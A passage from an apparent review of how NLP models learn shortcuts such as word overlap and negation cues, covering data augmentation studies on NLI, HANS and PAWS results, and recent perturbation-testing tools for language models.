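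The worst result was 55.0% on negation after training on insertions. Adding a detail to a hypothesis often turns an entailment into a neutral pair, whereas adding "not" usually produces a contradiction. The model may therefore have learned the wrong response to an extra word. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues saw a similar effect on tables, where training on changed numbers lowered accuracy on paraphrases.

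Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples while adding one kind of edit at a time, and accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the variety increased. But collecting more edits from the same workers soon stopped helping, and edited data was better than ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI when trained on the full edited dataset and 59.7% when trained on the same amount of ordinary data. RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8%, respectively.

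They also found that workers often created contradictions by adding "not" or "no", which probably explains the poor results on "and false is not true". In the original pairs, most hypotheses with a negation word were already contradictions, and the edits increased that share. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and entailment.

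### When extra examples remove a shortcut

Extra examples weaken a shortcut only if they change how well the cue predicts the label. Suppose a two-label dataset has 2,000 pairs, and a model predicts "entailed" whenever the premise and hypothesis share many words. The table shows how often that rule is right after different additions:

| Added examples | Many shared words, entailed | Many shared words, not entailed | Few shared words, entailed | Few shared words, not entailed | Rule is right |
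|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| 2,000 more of the same | 1,800 | 200 | 200 | 1,800 | 90% |
| 800 swapped sentences | 900 | 900 | 100 | 900 | 64% |
| 800 swapped sentences and 800 paraphrases | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 50% |

Doubling the dataset does not change how well word overlap predicts the label, and neither would adding paraphrases that leave the overlap unchanged. Swapping subjects and objects produces pairs that share all their words but in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Once the data includes 800 of these, high overlap no longer predicts either label. However, nine in ten pairs with low overlap are still labeled "not entailed", so the model would probably keep rejecting entailed hypotheses in unfamiliar wording. Fixing this requires adding entailed hypotheses reworded to share few words with the premise.

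At that point the overlap no longer helps, and the model has to rely on something else. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) tests whether the model then learns what the developer intended. The experiments trained small recurrent networks on sequences of ten numbers, where the correct label depended on an intended feature, such as two equal numbers next to each other. The cue was the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. In the 200,000 starting examples, the feature and the cue were either both present or both absent, so a network could score 100% just by detecting a 2.

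The researchers then added up to 100,000 sequences with only the cue, up to 100,000 with only the feature, or both. In NLI, the swapped sentences correspond to the cue-only sequences and the paraphrases to the feature-only ones. Adding cue-only sequences taught the networks not to rely on the cue, but didn't teach them to use the feature instead. Across 1,191 trained networks, it improved performance on cue-only sequences but had no significant effect on feature-only ones.

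Small additions could also do harm. As the number of sequences with only the feature rose to about 2,000, or 1% of the data, accuracy on those sequences improved, but accuracy on sequences without the feature stayed flat or fell. The networks had apparently switched from one bad rule, "no 2 means label 0", to another, "no 2 means label 1". Accuracy on all kinds of sequence rose only with larger additions. A developer who tested only on the kind of example added would see accuracy improve throughout.

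The result also depended on how hard the intended feature was to detect. When the feature was the number 1 anywhere in the sequence, networks learned it even if only one example in 10,000 separated it from the cue. When it was two adjacent equal numbers, networks often failed to use it properly even when sequences with only the cue were as common as those with both.

These networks were trained from scratch, whereas BERT and RoBERTa have already learned much about language. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that such models need fewer counterexamples but still need some. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MultiNLI in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, while *Right for the Wrong Reasons* counted 261. To test whether models learn from pairs like these, Tu and colleagues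 removed non-entailed examples from the training data, starting with those whose premise and hypothesis shared the most words.

Accuracy on HANS fell as more of the selected training examples were removed. Before any removal, RoBERTa-large scored 77.1% and the larger BERT scored 71.4%. Once 6.4% was gone, most pretrained models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the same number of examples at random lowered accuracy only slightly. The models' resistance to the word-overlap shortcut therefore came largely from a few training examples, and pretraining alone didn't provide it.

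Some patterns take more training examples to learn than others. Tu and colleagues compared HANS with PAWS, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" When they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of either kind, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly and barely reached 90%. PAWS sentences are more complex and average 21 words, compared with 9 in HANS. Rozen and colleagues also found complex sentences harder in their experiments with datives.

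In their experiments, BERT also took longer to learn counterexamples than ordinary examples, which helps explain why longer fine-tuning raises scores on HANS. A developer who ends training when accuracy on ordinary examples levels off may do so before the added examples have had their full effect.

Tu and colleagues also trained models on several related datasets at once, without adding any examples aimed at a particular shortcut. This significantly improved accuracy on the challenge sets and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. They attribute the gain to better learning from the few counterexamples already in the data.

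### Many kinds of change in language models

Tests of recent language models cover far more kinds of perturbation than the NLI studies do, but mostly in other tasks and without retraining. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool with 68 perturbations in 11 families, including typos, layout changes, added quotation marks, paraphrases and emotional introductions. The tool applies one perturbation at a time so that different researchers can test exactly the same change.

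Tran gives a few early results on multiple-choice science questions. Replacing words with others that people easily confuse with them had almost no net effect on any model's accuracy, but it changed around fifty of each model's answers. Even a doubled space could turn a right answer wrong.

*Brittlebench* (2026) tests open and commercial models on widely used benchmarks and finds that changes meant to preserve meaning lower performance by up to about 21% and account for up to half of the variation in scores. (Tran gives the drop as 12%, perhaps from another version of the study.) Tran also reports that a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of the cases studied, so a developer who chooses a model by its score on clean text may pick the less robust one.

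Neither paper trains a model on one type of change and tests it on another, so they show how widespread the problem is but not whether fixing one type helps with the others. The closest evidence is the prompting experiment by Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, in which a prompt about typing errors helped with all five kinds of edit, largely because it included worked examples.

A catalog like Tran's would make it easy to build a large grid for language models, but not every entry is safe to use as training data. Tran had Llama 3.3 70B judge whether altered texts kept their meaning. It accepted all the changes of layout, all the added quotation marks and spaces, and all the equivalent forms such as abbreviations, but only 74% of the changes to words, which include typing errors, dropped words and synonyms. The judge may be too strict with misspelled text that people read easily. Still, a developer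 who copied the original labels onto all the altered examples would probably add some wrong labels, mostly among the changes to words, the family closest to the word substitutions that NLI models handle worst.
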